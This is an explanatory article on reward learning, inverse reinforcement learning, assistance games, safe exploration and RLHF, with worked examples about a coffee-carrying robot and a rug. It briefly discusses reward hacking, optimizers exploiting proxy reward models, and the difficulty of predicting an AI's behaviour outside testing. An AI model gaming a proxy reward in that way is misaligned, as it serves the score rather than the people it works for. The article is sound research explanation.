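# What became of academic reward learning and safe reinforcement learning research after 2022

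## Four university research programmes before ChatGPT, and what ChatGPT changed

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. It is hard to write down a reward that captures what people want, so reward learning tries to infer one from people's behaviour or judgements. Safe reinforcement learning aims to keep the machine from doing damage, both while it learns and afterwards. From the mid-2010s until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a good deal of university work on AI safety belonged to one of these two branches, and most of it used very small simulated worlds. ChatGPT moved attention to language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, and to a way of tuning them that came out of reward learning.

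### A robot, a rug and a reward

Nearly all of this work shares one mathematical frame, the Markov decision process (MDP). Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a list of five things, $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, how likely each action is. Its value is the total discounted reward it can expect to collect:

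$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Suppose a household robot carries coffee from the kitchen to the study, with a rug in between. (The rug comes from a small grid world in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020); the numbers here are made up.) The state is the robot's square on the floor plan plus the condition of the rug. The robot can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. The people in the flat give 10 points for delivered coffee, minus 1 for every step and minus 5 for a dirty rug. Crossing the rug dirties it and takes four steps, while going round takes six. Leaving out discounting and wheel slip, crossing is worth 10 − 4 − 5 = 1 and going round is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so the best policy is to go round.

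If the designer forgets to mention the rug, the robot optimizes a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true one. Crossing the rug now scores 6 and going round still scores 4, so the robot crosses. The true reward for crossing is only 1, compared with 4 for going round, and the difference of 3 is the policy's regret.

Could the robot have learned about the rug by watching a resident make the same trip? Only with some assumption about how wants turn into behaviour. Perfect rationality is too strict: a single absent-minded walk across the rug would prove that nobody minds dirt. The usual choice is to treat people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose an option $c$ with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

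$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how rational the person is. At zero the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows towards infinity they always pick the best option. With $\beta = 1$, a resident who cares about the rug walks round it 95% of the time, and one who doesn't care does so 12% of the time. A robot that starts at 50% and sees the resident walk round the rug once should then assign an 89% probability to the resident caring about it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same walk raises the probability to only 56%, so the robot's conclusion depends heavily on a parameter it can't observe.

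Jeon and colleagues showed that the formula applies to different kinds of human behaviour. A demonstration is a choice among all the routes the person could have taken, and switching the robot off is a choice because the person could have let it carry on. They also justified the formula as the least committal (maximum-entropy) description of somebody who settles for nearly the best option on average. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to another model of noisy choice, favoured by marketing researchers, in which people maximize a utility that fluctuates at random.

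The more worrying objection is that people's mistakes aren't random. A resident may cut across the corner of the rug every morning out of habit. Just before ChatGPT, Laidlaw and Dragan at Berkeley proposed a replacement model in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) that allows for consistent errors of this kind. They argue persuasively that a model can't be used to infer an unknown reward if it can't explain what people do when the reward is known.

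### The four programmes as they stood in 2022

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a Markov decision process with the reward missing and a record of someone's behaviour, and looks for the reward that best explains that behaviour. Stuart Russell of Berkeley introduced the problem in 1998. Part of the appeal is that a reward can still apply when the environment changes. If the furniture moves, a memorized route becomes useless, but the goal of keeping the rug clean still holds. In the best-known application, researchers at Stanford learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. A long-standing difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere. Arora and Doshi, at the University of Georgia, also noted that the field had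 no standard set of test problems and found that existing methods did not scale reasonably past a few dozen states or ten actions, though they saw some promise in versions that used neural networks.

Assistance games were largely a Berkeley project. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified two flaws in using plain IRL to build a helpful robot. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that watches a person make coffee each morning and adopts the reward it infers will try to get coffee for itself. The second is that a person who makes coffee quietly and efficiently teaches the robot less than one who shows it where the spare coffee is and lets it ask what the button with the steam symbol does. The paper therefore put the person and robot in a cooperative game with a shared reward that only the person knows. On the podcast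 AXRP (2021), the host Daniel Filan told Hadfield-Menell that the old way was to pick an objective, plug it in and press go, whereas a designer who thinks in assistance games expects the objective to be wrong and wants the system to check in. The test problems were small. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) used a kitchen in which a person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, can't say which, and cooks alongside a robot that has to guess. Earlier methods could not solve even kitchen problems like this one.

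Work on side effects began with what designers leave out of the reward. If a vase stands on the coffee robot's shortest route and the reward doesn't mention it, the robot will knock it over. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. It gives real examples, such as a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it went on cleaning. The research mostly used grid worlds, however. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a box-pushing puzzle in which a careless push can't be undone. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues, also at DeepMind, tested agents on a vase, a box and a sushi conveyor belt. The sushi tests for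 the opposite fault, where an agent prevents changes it should allow, such as a diner eating the sushi. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Oregon State, Michigan and Berkeley also worked on the problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues thought the reliance on toy problems was holding the area back, and set up a public collection of real incidents to help reduce it.

Safe exploration research addresses the risk that a robot learning by trial and error has to try actions before it knows what they do. At the top of a staircase, for example, it could fall. This was much the largest of the four literatures and had the strongest ties to engineering. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a 2021 review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues at the University of Toronto, reports that the field had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand in a few years. ETH Zurich and Berkeley were also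 important centres. Some methods let the robot go only where it can get back from. Others start from a region known to be safe and enlarge it carefully, or replace each dangerous action with the nearest safe one. Test environments ranged from grid worlds to simulated physics and, occasionally, real hardware, but the review still described much of the work on constrained problems as confined to "rather naive simulated tasks".

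### The plan to read human values off behaviour

In the mid-2010s these ideas suggested an overall strategy for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Researchers would collect a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and run IRL on it to recover a reward function that represents human values. They would then use RL to train an AI to maximize that function. People in the field knew this was naive, but it was a sensible guess given the AI of the time.

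The most impressive AI systems at the time played games. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and its reward was simply whether it won or lost. Programs like it could evidently get very good at maximizing whatever reward they had, but they learned nothing about people. It therefore seemed that competence would come anyway and that the missing part was the reward. OpenAI did not announce GPT-2, an early language model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, until February 2019. There was still little evidence that one system might learn both skills and a working knowledge of what people want from the same text.

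Researchers knew the objections too. If a resident crosses the rug, she may not care about dirt, or she may care and always forget, and more footage of her crossing it won't show which. She may also not know yet what she wants. Lawrence Chan, as an intern and then a student at Berkeley, studied that last possibility in a 2019 paper on what he and his co-authors called the assistive multi-armed bandit. In this setting, a person repeatedly suggests one of several options, a robot decides which one to take, and the person learns how good an option is only by experiencing it. A robot that ignores that the person is still learning can prevent her from ever discovering what she likes. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan stands by the idea but worries that the setting was too simple to be interesting, and sees no obvious way to build the insight into a usable algorithm.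 A lot of other work from those years arguably had the same limitations.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made ChatGPT possible, roughly follows that plan but without most of the theory. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps used to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes ChatGPT's training in the same three steps.

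1. Imitation. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good replies. The company then trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward model. The contractors ranked different replies to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. From these rankings OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and a reply and outputs one number, higher for replies that people would prefer.
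3. Reinforcement learning. The imitation model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and an RL algorithm adjusted the model towards higher scores. No human rated anything at this stage.

The last step has a safeguard that comes up constantly in later work. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the reply, $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_0$ for the imitation model it started from. Training then maximizes, on average,

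$$r(x, y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The second term penalizes drift from the imitation model. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the model starts writing things that the imitation model would almost never have written, the penalty grows and offsets the gain in score. (Many papers write the coefficient $\lambda$ as $\beta$, which is unrelated to the $\beta$ of Boltzmann rationality.) The penalty is needed because the reward model, as in the example of the forgotten rug, is only a proxy. It is reliable at best on the sort of text it has seen, and an unrestrained optimizer will find strange replies that score well but aren't good. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats some such restraint as necessary for this reason.

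Contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies about 85% of the time.

What did RLHF take from reward learning? The basic move, certainly: learn the reward from people, then optimize it. It took the model of human choice as well. With only two options, A and B, the Boltzmann formula reduces to

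$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r_A - r_B))}$$

and this, with $\beta$ set to 1, is the standard formula for fitting a reward model to comparisons. The ancestry isn't in doubt either. Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF to work from 2017 and 2018 that trained simulated robots and Atari players from human feedback.

The list of things left out is longer. Each training episode is one prompt, one reply and one score, so almost nothing remains of the MDP's chain of states. A reward model gives a single number with no record of uncertainty, unlike the robot in the flat, which ended up 89% sure about the rug. The system also has no particular person whose goal it must discover, which matters most to people who work on assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) explains that the assistant in such a game is unsure of the user's goal and so has a reason to interact with her to learn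 it, and that it gains nothing by deceiving her because its payoff depends on her true reward and not on the feedback. Side effects and safe exploration were left out entirely, which was reasonable at the time because a bad reply in training does no physical damage.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with "human values". Lambert notes in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* that the mathematical guarantees of RL did not carry over with its algorithms. He adds that developers train the reward model to predict comparisons but need it to produce a good policy, which is a different target.

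RLHF has also become less central since then. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes it as one component of a longer process, alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for tasks whose answers can be checked, as in mathematics. Such a reward doesn't have to be learned from people, and it is closer to AlphaGo's win-or-lose reward than to anything in the four programmes.

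### One research group at the turn

*Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) covers work from May 2022 to April 2023 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's group at Berkeley and the home of assistance games. ChatGPT was released near the middle of that period, and Russell calls the release a turning point, but most of the research he lists had not changed direction. Its themes were assistance games, recommender systems, attacks on deep learning systems, cooperation between agents, and social impacts. The publications include a study of how far data can determine a reward, a formal definition of reward hacking (scoring well on a proxy while doing badly by the true reward), and work on learning from several human teachers at once. Only one paper in the list has language models in its title, a working paper by Chan and others about predicting the next word. This is partly due to the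 delay between doing research and publishing it, so the list is poor evidence of how CHAI chose to respond to ChatGPT.

The focus of CHAI's events changed faster. In October 2022, CHAI brought 51 people together to draft a research agenda for provably safe AI. At its June 2023 workshop, which drew over 200 people, language-model alignment came first among eight subjects, ahead of human value learning.

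Russell still supported the group's approach. He argued that proofs of safety mattered more than ever, because nobody designs a large language model in the traditional sense or knows the principles it works by. As evidence, he said that CHAI researchers had beaten superhuman Go systems with a silly strategy that no human player would fall for. He also wanted CHAI to put more effort into regulation. In November 2026 CHAI still described itself as a lab devoted to "re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles".

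### Three senses of survival

Whether ideas like these survived depends on which of three tests is used. The first is whether researchers still use the formal definition: the same MDP, the same Boltzmann formula, the same game between a human who knows the reward and an assistant who doesn't. The second is whether researchers still work on the same problem, even with entirely different tools. The third is whether later work descends from the earlier work. Similarity alone doesn't establish descent. The later work must cite the earlier work in support of its argument, reuse a formula from it, or come from the same researchers continuing their own project.

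All of these hold for *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), a Berkeley paper co-authored by Russell. It studies how an observer can infer the reward of someone who is still learning to act well. It uses a standard MDP, takes a Boltzmann-rational learner as one of its two models of the person, and cites Chan's 2019 bandit paper as the closest earlier work. It extends Chan's setting from a single repeated choice to sequences of states, and aims to estimate the reward itself rather than to help the person.

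More often the answers differ. RLHF is clearly a descendant of reward learning and works on its central problem. It keeps the Boltzmann formula for pairs of options but drops nearly everything an assistance game would add. In other cases only a word may survive, as when a company calls its product an assistant although no one there has solved, or even written down, an assistance game.

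## What behaviour can reveal about a person's goals

The plan to infer human values from behaviour depended on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The most thorough study of whether IRL could do this came out in 2023 and 2024, when much of the field had already moved on to language models. IRL's success turned out to depend mostly on how well the observer understands human error and whether anyone uses the learned reward in a new setting.

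### Inferring a goal and copying behaviour

In the exact form of the IRL problem, the observer knows a person's whole policy $\pi$ and every part of the Markov decision process except the reward $R$. To infer $R$ from $\pi$, the observer needs a behavioural model, a rule $f$ that maps any reward to the policy a person with that reward would follow. The observer then looks for a reward $R_H$ such that $f(R_H) = \pi$. This is the easiest version of the problem, because real observers see only samples of the policy.

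Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), took the simplest behavioural model, a person who always acts optimally, and characterized the full set of rewards that fit. Songhwai Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy is optimal exactly when, for every state $s$ and every action $a$,

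$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s') \;\geq\; \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

The person's chosen action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition, because every state then has a value of zero.

Imitation skips the reward and learns directly which action the person takes in each state, although an imitator can use IRL as a tool. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. That is enough for flying a helicopter, but not for finding out what somebody wants, which is the purpose Skalse and Abate (2023) had in mind when they asked how far IRL can be trusted in *Misspecification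 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Many rewards for one best route

A smaller version of the flat with the coffee and the rug has three states: kitchen, hall and study. From the kitchen, a resident can cross the rug straight to the study for 5 points (10 for the coffee, minus 5 for the dirt). She can also walk to the hall for 0 points and from there to the study for 10. The episode ends when she reaches the study. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the route through the hall is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, which is more than 5, so she takes it.

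Now give each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward of every move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this change, known as potential shaping, in 1999. The table shows two examples. Shaping A uses potentials of 2 for the kitchen, 20 for the hall and 0 for the study. Shaping B uses 0, −500 and 0 for the same rooms.

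| | Original | Shaping A | Shaping B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to study, across the rug | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 16 | −450 |
| Hall to study | 10 | −10 | 510 |
| Total for crossing | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Total for going round ($\gamma = 0.9$) | 9 | 7 | 9 |

Going round wins by 4 points every time. Along any route, each move cancels the potential that the previous move added, after discounting, so only the starting state's potential remains. The totals for all routes from the kitchen therefore shift by the same amount. But the rewards suggest very different preferences. Under shaping A, the resident seems to love the hall and dislike bringing coffee from it.

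Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so the data can't determine which one is true. This problem is called partial identifiability. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes nobody's preferences. More varied data can reduce the rest, at least if people act optimally, and observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of transition probabilities would remove it.

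### Telling wants from mistakes

However, people don't act optimally, and an observer who is wrong about how goals lead to behaviour has a misspecified model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behaviour would let an algorithm learn a person's goals and mistakes together.

1. Behaviour results from a reward and a planner $p$, which stands for all of a person's rationality and biases, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The observer knows $\pi$ perfectly and wants to recover both parts.
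2. For every reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour. The resident who walks round the rug may hate dirt and plan well. She may love dirt and always pick the worst option, or want nothing and move by reflex. So the behaviour alone rules out no reward, and whatever the robot then does for her, some possible reward makes its regret at least half of the worst possible.
3. The natural remedy is Occam's razor: prefer the simplest pair of planner and reward, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Since any pair that fits can reproduce the policy, it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs come close to this minimum. One consists of a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward and a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does.
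4. Flipping the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of any reward it receives leaves behaviour unchanged. It adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.
5. A pair that people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures, and even within one person.

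They conclude that an observer needs beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation can supply them. They call these beliefs normative assumptions.

The fifth step is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. The third and fourth assume a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer is a single character. But the fourth step is the most damaging, and it doesn't depend on the fifth. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the same result, compares it with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. Preferences are different, because an assistant that serves a goal and one that serves its opposite will act very differently.

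One reply is to accept the conclusion and add the assumptions. People judge each other's wants and lapses all the time and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions, but writing them down is harder. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong imagines someone who keeps ordering Sichuan hot pot and recommends it to friends. She presumably likes the food, unless she owes money to a mobster who owns the restaurant. The evidence is also weaker if the restaurant belongs to her child or her boss, for different reasons. Rohin Shah, who had defended assistance games in the discussion, agreed that it would be "very strange and probably unsafe" to infer rewards on the assumption that people are rational.

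Others have built known biases into the behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews several such attempts, including models of people who discount the future hyperbolically (so that their priorities shift as a reward gets closer) and of people who dislike risk. In a 2021 study, Chan, Critch and Dragan found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve, which is probably the most encouraging practical result for IRL in this literature.

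A third group tried to learn the behavioural model from data. Shah and colleagues did this in 2019 by learning the biases and the reward in separate steps, but ran into serious practical difficulties. The impossibility argument doesn't rule out their approach, because it concerns learning both at once with only simplicity as a guide. None of these replies yields a perfect model of a person, so IRL's usefulness depends heavily on how much error it can tolerate.

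### How much error IRL can tolerate

Skalse and Abate, both at Oxford, answered this for the three behavioural models that most IRL algorithms use.

An optimal person always takes a best action. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the exponential formula uses $Q^{*}(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly from then on. A maximum-causal-entropy person maximizes reward plus a bonus, with weight $\alpha$, for keeping her own choices random. The bonus makes her avoid plans that a single slip would ruin, so she might take a direct train over a slightly faster route with tight connections.

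| Behavioural model | What perfect data reveal | Errors in the model that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The best policies, but usually not the ranking of the others | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | The ranking of all policies | For the ranking, only a wrong $\beta$. For the best policies, any error as long as the person takes the best action most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | The ranking of all policies | For the ranking, only a wrong $\alpha$ |

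Noisy people reveal more about their goals than perfect planners do, because how often they make a mistake depends on how much worse the mistake is. With $\beta = 1$, the resident in the three-state flat goes round 98% of the time when crossing is worth 5 points, but would do so only 73% of the time if it were worth 8. A perfect planner would go round every time in both cases.

The condition for recovering the best policies is fairly easy to meet. The inference still works if a resident cuts across the rug one morning in five. But if she does it most mornings out of habit, inference with a Boltzmann-rational model will wrongly attribute the habit to a preference.

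Skalse and colleagues developed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a distance that measures how wrong a learned reward is. STARC first removes potential shaping and any differences between outcomes that average out in the given environment. It then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are. Without rescaling, doubling a reward could move it a long way without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative would be close together despite ranking all policies in opposite orders. In the version that Skalse and Abate use, 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 means that they rank them in reverse. A small distance guarantees that optimizing one reward loses little as measured by the other, and a large distance guarantees that some policy change looks good by one reward but is much worse by the other. Skalse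 and colleagues proved that any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

By this measure, a reward learned with the Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy model is at distance 0 from the true reward if the model is correct and the reward is used in the environment where it was learned. But if the discount factor or the transition probabilities change at all, rewards that fit the same behaviour equally well can be at distance 1.

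Shaping B shows how this can happen. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it fits the resident's behaviour perfectly. At $\gamma = 0.89$, going round is worth −450 + 0.89 × 510 = 3.9 and crossing is still worth 5, so a robot with this reward crosses the rug. Under the original reward, going round is still better, at 8.9 against 5. Because the flat has only one decision, the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders at this discount.

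A change in the surroundings can do the same. Suppose crossing stains the rug half the time, and the 5 points for crossing are the average of 10 for a clean crossing and 0 for a stain. A reward of 0 for a clean crossing and 10 for a stain has the same average, so it predicts the same behaviour. If the rug is replaced with a paler one that stains 95% of the time, crossing is worth 0.5 points under the true reward and 9.5 under the swapped one. Going round is worth 9 points, so only the swapped reward now predicts crossing.

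A similar problem arises when an observer misjudges how the person discounts the future or how the person's world works. However small the mistake, it is impossible to guarantee that the error in the learned reward stays below a distance of 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardized rewards. Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising because researchers usually choose that number rather arbitrarily.

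Skalse and Abate also showed that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. This result deserves less weight because the proof relies on people who hardly care about anything. Their behaviour is close to random, so a slight change can make a faint preference look like its opposite. Skalse and Abate note that such rewards are unlikely in practice.

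The other negative results call for similar caution because they are about the worst case. Shaping B needs a penalty of 450 points that a bonus of 510 almost exactly cancels, and few people would propose such a reward for somebody fetching coffee. Skalse and Abate pointed out in their 2023 paper that some of the counterexamples disappear if the observer can rule out enough rewards in advance. The theorems show that behaviour and a standard model of the person don't guarantee a good reward, but not how often a sensible algorithm with sensible prior beliefs would go wrong.

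### The original plan in the light of the theory

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an overview of his doctoral work, Skalse writes that IRL has far more data to learn from than RLHF because it needs no human labels. He thought IRL might be feasible if errors in the reward stay roughly proportional to errors in the behavioural model, but that otherwise "we should probably give up on IRL". By that standard the worst-case results count against IRL, but Skalse and Abate's milder advice in the 2024 paper is to use it cautiously, check the rewards it learns and perhaps combine it with other sources of data.

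The results are worse for the plan to learn human values from a huge record of behaviour than for IRL in general. The positive guarantees hold only when the learned reward is used in the environment where people were observed. The plan was to give the reward to a powerful AI, which could do things that nobody in the record could do and would change the world as it acted. This would put the reward in a new environment, where the guarantees no longer hold. More data of the same kind would not help, because the problem remains even when the observer knows the whole policy. A workable version would need explicit assumptions about human psychology and about which goals are plausible, and its safety would depend on those assumptions.

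These theorems can't be the main reason the plan fell out of favour, because most of them appeared after RLHF had taken over. Skalse says people sometimes ask him whether reinforcement learning is outdated compared with language models. He answers that optimizing a reward can take a system far beyond what people already know how to do, while imitation can't. The rise of training on tasks with checkable answers supports him, although the rewards in that training don't come from watching people.

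### Extensions since 2025

Work on the theory has continued on a modest scale. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that Skalse's approach to ambiguity sorts problems into safe and unsafe without measuring how bad the unsafe ones are. They also criticize most existing algorithms for picking an arbitrary reward among those that fit the data and treating it as the true one. They propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit.

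Suppose a robot has learned only that a stain harms the resident by between 1 and 10 points, and the clean route in a new flat takes 4 points of extra effort. If it takes the route that leaves a stain, it may lose up to 6 points compared with the better choice. If it takes the clean route, it can lose at most 3, so it should take that one. (Choosing between the routes with a suitably weighted coin would reduce the worst expected loss to 2.) If even the smallest worst-case loss is too high, the robot needs more information before it acts. Lazzati and Metelli turned this idea into an efficient algorithm for one task, estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another, and tried it in a proof-of-concept experiment.

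*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) breaks maximum-entropy IRL down into standard prediction problems, estimating first the person's policy and then the values behind it. This makes the computation easier, but if the person doesn't fit the model, the reward being estimated is still well defined and may not be the person's own. The 2026 Berkeley paper on people who are still learning addresses this old difficulty by changing the model of the person. Other researchers have applied IRL to language models, where the same ambiguity arises.

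In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), the observed agent is an AI. The paper extends the study of partial identifiability from an agent's rewards to its whole model of the world, including its beliefs about cause and effect. Many such models can fit the same record of behaviour, so the paper tries to work out which actions remain possible when the agent's circumstances change. An overseer who has watched an AI system only in testing faces much the same problem as the robot that watched the resident walk round the rug.

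## Inverse reinforcement learning applied to language models

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behavior, and it can infer the wrong one if its model of how actions change the environment is wrong. This error is much less likely with text, because each new state is the old text plus one more token. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a Markov decision process with only the reward missing. This makes it well suited to IRL, which several groups have tried, mostly since 2024.

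### Text generation as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually treats a whole reply as one action. The token-level Markov decision process (MDP) instead divides the reply into tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model produces one at a time. The state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. If the text so far is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the next state is always "The color of the sky is". The language model is the policy, since it gives a probability for every possible next token. With a discount factor of 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300, while a lower factor favours the shorter answer.

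Known transitions remove some classical difficulties. Researchers don't have to estimate them, so they can't estimate them wrongly. The problem with clean and stained crossings of the rug, where two different rewards had the same average, can't arise when every action has exactly one outcome. Practice is also harmless, because a computer can generate as many replies as time allows. These advantages last only while the model writes alone. Once a user answers or a program returns a result, the next state depends on something outside the model, and the transitions are unknown again.

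The ambiguity from potential shaping remains. Suppose that completing the sentence with "is blue" is worth 1 point. One reward function could give 0 for "is" and 1 for "blue". Another could give 5 for "is" and −4 for "blue", and also subtract 5 from the reward for every other word that might follow "is". Both favour the same sentences, so researchers cannot tell from any amount of text which word earned the point. Scoring whole replies avoids this problem but leaves a smaller ambiguity, because adding 10 points to every reply to the same prompt doesn't change how the replies rank. Researchers still have to assume some link between what people write and what they want.

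### From demonstrations to a reward

The simplest way to use written demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, the imitation step of RLHF, which raises the probability of each token the demonstrator wrote. The model learns from the demonstrator's text but later has to continue its own, so one odd word leads to an unfamiliar state where another becomes more likely. Sun and van der Schaar cite a classic result that if an imitator errs at a rate of $\epsilon$ in the demonstrator's states, the bound on its total errors over $T$ steps grows with $T^2\epsilon$. If it can train in the states it reaches itself, with the expert correcting it, the bound grows only with $T\epsilon$. For a reply of 100 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are 10 and 0.1 respectively, ignoring a constant.

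IRL methods let the model practise on its own replies, with a learned reward in place of the absent expert. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, look for the reward $r$ such that a model trained on $r$ would be as likely as possible to write the demonstrations. With the usual KL penalty on drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, the model that best optimizes $r$ has a known form:

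$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\lambda)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann formula with $1/\lambda$ in the role of $\beta$, except that each reply also counts in proportion to how likely the starting model was to write it. The search for $r$ then becomes a loop:

1. The current model writes its own reply to a prompt that has a demonstration.
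2. An update to the reward raises the score of the demonstration and lowers the score of the model's reply.
3. Reinforcement learning moves the model towards higher scores, subject to the KL penalty.
4. The loop starts again with replies from the updated model.

Cheng and colleagues point out that this closely resembles RLHF, which also contrasts the rewards of two replies. Unlike in RLHF, nobody compares the replies, because the demonstration is always treated as the better one.

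Adversarial imitation learning uses a similar loop but gets its reward from a second model, the discriminator, which estimates the probability $D$ that a reply came from the demonstrator and not from the model in training. A common choice of reward is $\log D - \log(1 - D)$. If the demonstrator is three times as likely as the model to write a certain reply, $D$ is 0.75 and the reward is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Once the model writes that reply as often as the demonstrator does, $D$ is 0.5 and the reward is 0. If the model imitates the demonstrator perfectly, the reward is therefore zero for every reply and doesn't explain why the demonstrator writes as she does. The maximum-likelihood reward doesn't vanish, because it compares the demonstrator with the starting model, which stays fixed.

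### Imitation with an implied reward

The adversarial loop is expensive and often unstable. At Google DeepMind, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reworked an existing IRL algorithm into one that needs neither a discriminator nor fresh replies from the model. For each demonstrated token $a$, which takes the text from state $s$ to state $s'$, training minimizes

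$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + c\,\bigl(\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, v(s')\bigr)^2$$

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and it is all that remains when $c$ is 0. In the second term, $v(s)$ is the value of the text so far, computed from the same network outputs as the next-token probabilities. The expression in brackets is the reward this token would need for a noisy optimizer to choose tokens with the model's probabilities. The second term keeps these implied rewards small, which makes the values of successive states consistent with each other.

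The second, squared term also resolves the ambiguity due to shaping by selecting one reward from the many that fit. In plain fine-tuning, adding the same number to all of the network's outputs in one state shifts $v(s)$ without changing the probabilities, so the implied rewards are largely arbitrary.

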